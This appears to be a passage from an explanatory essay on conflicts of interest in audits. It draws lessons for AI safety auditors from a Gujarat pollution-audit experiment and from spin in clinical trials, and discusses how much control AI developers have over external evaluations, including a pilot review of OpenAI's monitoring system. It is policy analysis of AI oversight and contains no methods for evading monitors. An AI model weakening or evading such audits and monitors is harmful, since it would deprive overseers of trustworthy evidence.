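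The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. This average depends partly on a few extreme plants, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings nearly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

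The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They tentatively estimate that the whole reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

### From factories to chatbots

An AI developer that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a plant in Gujarat does. The chatbot's cutoff between 4 and 5 harmful answers is also as sharp as a legal limit, so a regulator could look for the same clustering just below the cutoff. Honest audits of chatbots with a true rate of 1% end with 4 harmful answers about as often as with 5 (17.6% of the time each). If 20 such audits ended with either 4 or 5, the chance that 16 or more of them ended with 4 would be less than 1%. The regulator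 would need a rough idea of the chatbots' true rates, because honest audits of chatbots with a true rate of 0.5% would end with 4 twice as often as with 5.

There are still too few AI audits for this check. AI auditors also often design their own tests, whereas pollution auditors follow standard measurement procedures, so two honest AI auditors can get different results. The Gujarat auditors apparently invented readings. There is no comparable evidence against AI auditors, and pressure is more likely to affect the scope of their work, the wording of their reports and how they grade debatable answers. A more truthful audit may also change little unless someone can penalise the developer, as the regulator could penalise the plants.

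The experiment also doesn't show what auditors do when a result is inconclusive. The pollution readings were either above or below a limit, and the auditors misreported them. Medicine is a better source of evidence on how people present results that don't settle a question.

### Favourable reports of unclear trials

A clinical trial with a statistically non-significant main result has not shown that the treatment works better than the alternative. Its researchers may still present the result favourably, which is known as spin. Boutron and colleagues (2010) examined 72 such trials and found spin in 49 of the abstracts (68%) and in the main text of 44 of the papers (61%), as reported in *"Spin" in wound care research*. They did not assume dishonesty, and listed ignorance and unconscious bias among the possible causes.

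Reports with spin often emphasise a significant result in a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients, according to *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology*. The chatbot's auditor could do the same by looking at the results, picking out the answers about painkillers, and opening the report with the finding that none of them was harmful.

Reviews of other fields also found spin in more than half of the trials they examined. These reviews include *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*, *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, and *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin*, which covers acupuncture.

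| Field | Trials with a non-significant main result | Trials with spin |
|---|---|---|
| Medical journals (Boutron and colleagues) | 72 | 49 (68%), in the abstract |
| Children's dentistry | 51 | 40 (78%), in the abstract |
| Acupuncture | 78 | 44 (56%), in the abstract's conclusion |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 59 | 31 (53%), in the article |

Reviewers have to judge what counts as spin, so small differences between the fields mean little. The obstetrics review found no association between spin and funding source. With only 59 trials, it could easily have missed a real association, but the result is consistent with the idea that researchers want a clear success even without a paying client. Changing who pays AI auditors may therefore leave part of the problem in place.

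Registering a trial in advance may reduce spin. In the acupuncture review, 13 of 27 preregistered trials had spin, compared with 17 of 26 unregistered ones. The difference is 17 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −9 to +43, so the comparison is inconclusive.

### Who can edit the report

A developer that can edit an audit report could remove doubts that the auditor carefully recorded. METR and Redwood Research accepted some restrictive terms when they each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in the summer of 2026 to test its internal monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those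 redactions, though they had been able to in some earlier evaluations.

UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that, according to the evaluators, the pilot was not intended to provide full public transparency, and that they expected more openness in future. The summary did report flaws, so these terms did not produce a clean verdict, but the public can't tell what reservations the 61 pages contain. This matters particularly for an inconclusive finding, because a short summary can easily leave out the reasons for doubt.

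AI companies have had different amounts of control over what METR publishes about them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and received private reports. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but METR says they had no editorial control. For METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the whole post. METR disclosed this requirement at the top of the post.

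thezvi quotes more detailed terms for Apollo Research's current work at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

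| Engagement in 2026 | What the company controls | What the assessor can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company exercise, from February | Which non-public evidence appears | Its own conclusions, without editorial control by the companies |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Approval of the whole post | That the company had to approve it |
| Monitoring pilot, July to August | Redaction of sensitive information | A broad summary, without independently disclosing redactions |
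| Apollo's assessment, from November | Redaction of confidential information; confirmation of what employees said | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |

Apollo's right to explain what is missing lets readers lower their confidence accordingly, but OpenAI can limit the evidence before Apollo sees it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the company may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though not merely because it is unfavourable. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

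### Reasons to avoid a clear verdict

Auditors also have reasons to prefer an inconclusive verdict. A chatbot that deserves to pass might still give harmful answers to 1% of relevant requests. At a million such requests a month, that is 10,000 harmful answers, any of which could appear in a newspaper next to the auditor's name. A fail could lead to a dispute with the developer. An inconclusive verdict is hard to prove wrong, so an auditor that gives many of them may be protecting itself rather than being especially honest.

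The demand for a clear answer is often reasonable too. A hospital has to decide whether to use the chatbot, and if the auditor doesn't help, it may rely on the developer's advertising. Delay can also keep a better system from people who need it. An auditor can meet this demand without overstating the evidence by saying what the agreed plan requires after an inconclusive result.

Some assessors have resisted the pressure to publish a clean verdict. In a post that OpenAI had to approve, METR admitted that it had no robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research's public list of its assessments, *Scheming research*, includes its refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't tell how often a developer's influence does produce a clean verdict, because they can't see unpublished assessments or wording that an assessor softened in advance. Well-known organisations can probably refuse a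 client more easily than a new firm that needs its first contract.

### Which remedies would help

Developers could pay into a common fund that gives each auditor a fixed fee. Auditors would then not risk losing their fee over an unwelcome verdict, and a high enough fee would cover a proper test. But Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay without monitoring would have achieved little in Gujarat, because auditors could have kept the money or returned it to their clients. A fund also wouldn't stop an assessor such as METR from depending on developers for access. Kokotajlo wants laws that require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Even the Illinois law lets the developer hire its own auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat.

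If an independent body assigns auditors at random, a developer can't shop for a lenient one. There are so few AI assessors that a draw from the whole field would often pick one without the right skills, since an expert on biological risks can't easily replace one on deceptive behaviour. The body could instead draw from the two or three qualified assessors without a conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about a client, as auditors of frontier developers probably do. The developer must not be able to dismiss the auditor during the assignment.

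A second auditor could repeat the 500 attempts, but a different count would prove little. If the first auditor found 4 harmful answers and the second found 9, a result at least this favourable to the first auditor would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Regrading the original 500 answers is a better check on the auditor because it removes sampling error and exposes each doubtful decision. The second graders shouldn't know the original grades or how close the result was to the cutoff. If they check a random 20% of audits, an auditor who has skewed the grading in five audits has a 67% chance of having at least one of those five checked.

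The contract should let the auditor publish the verdict, the number of attempts and harmful answers, the interval and the decision rule without the developer's approval. These facts rarely contain trade secrets or instructions for attackers. The developer could still redact sensitive details, but the auditor should be free to say that the developer redacted something and whether this affects the conclusion. Auditors could start asking for these rights now, since no new institution is needed. Preferably they would ask together, because a developer could otherwise hire an auditor who doesn't ask.

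Each auditor could publish the shares of its audits that ended in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result, including audits that the developer stopped early. This would make it easy to spot an auditor who never reports an inconclusive result on samples of 500. But the shares also depend on how good the clients' systems are, and customers might see a high share of inconclusive results as a sign of incompetence, which would increase the pressure to publish a clean verdict. The record should therefore list the sample size, cutoff and count for every audit, so that readers can see whether an auditor's inconclusive results come from short tests and whether its passes cluster at exactly 4 harmful answers.
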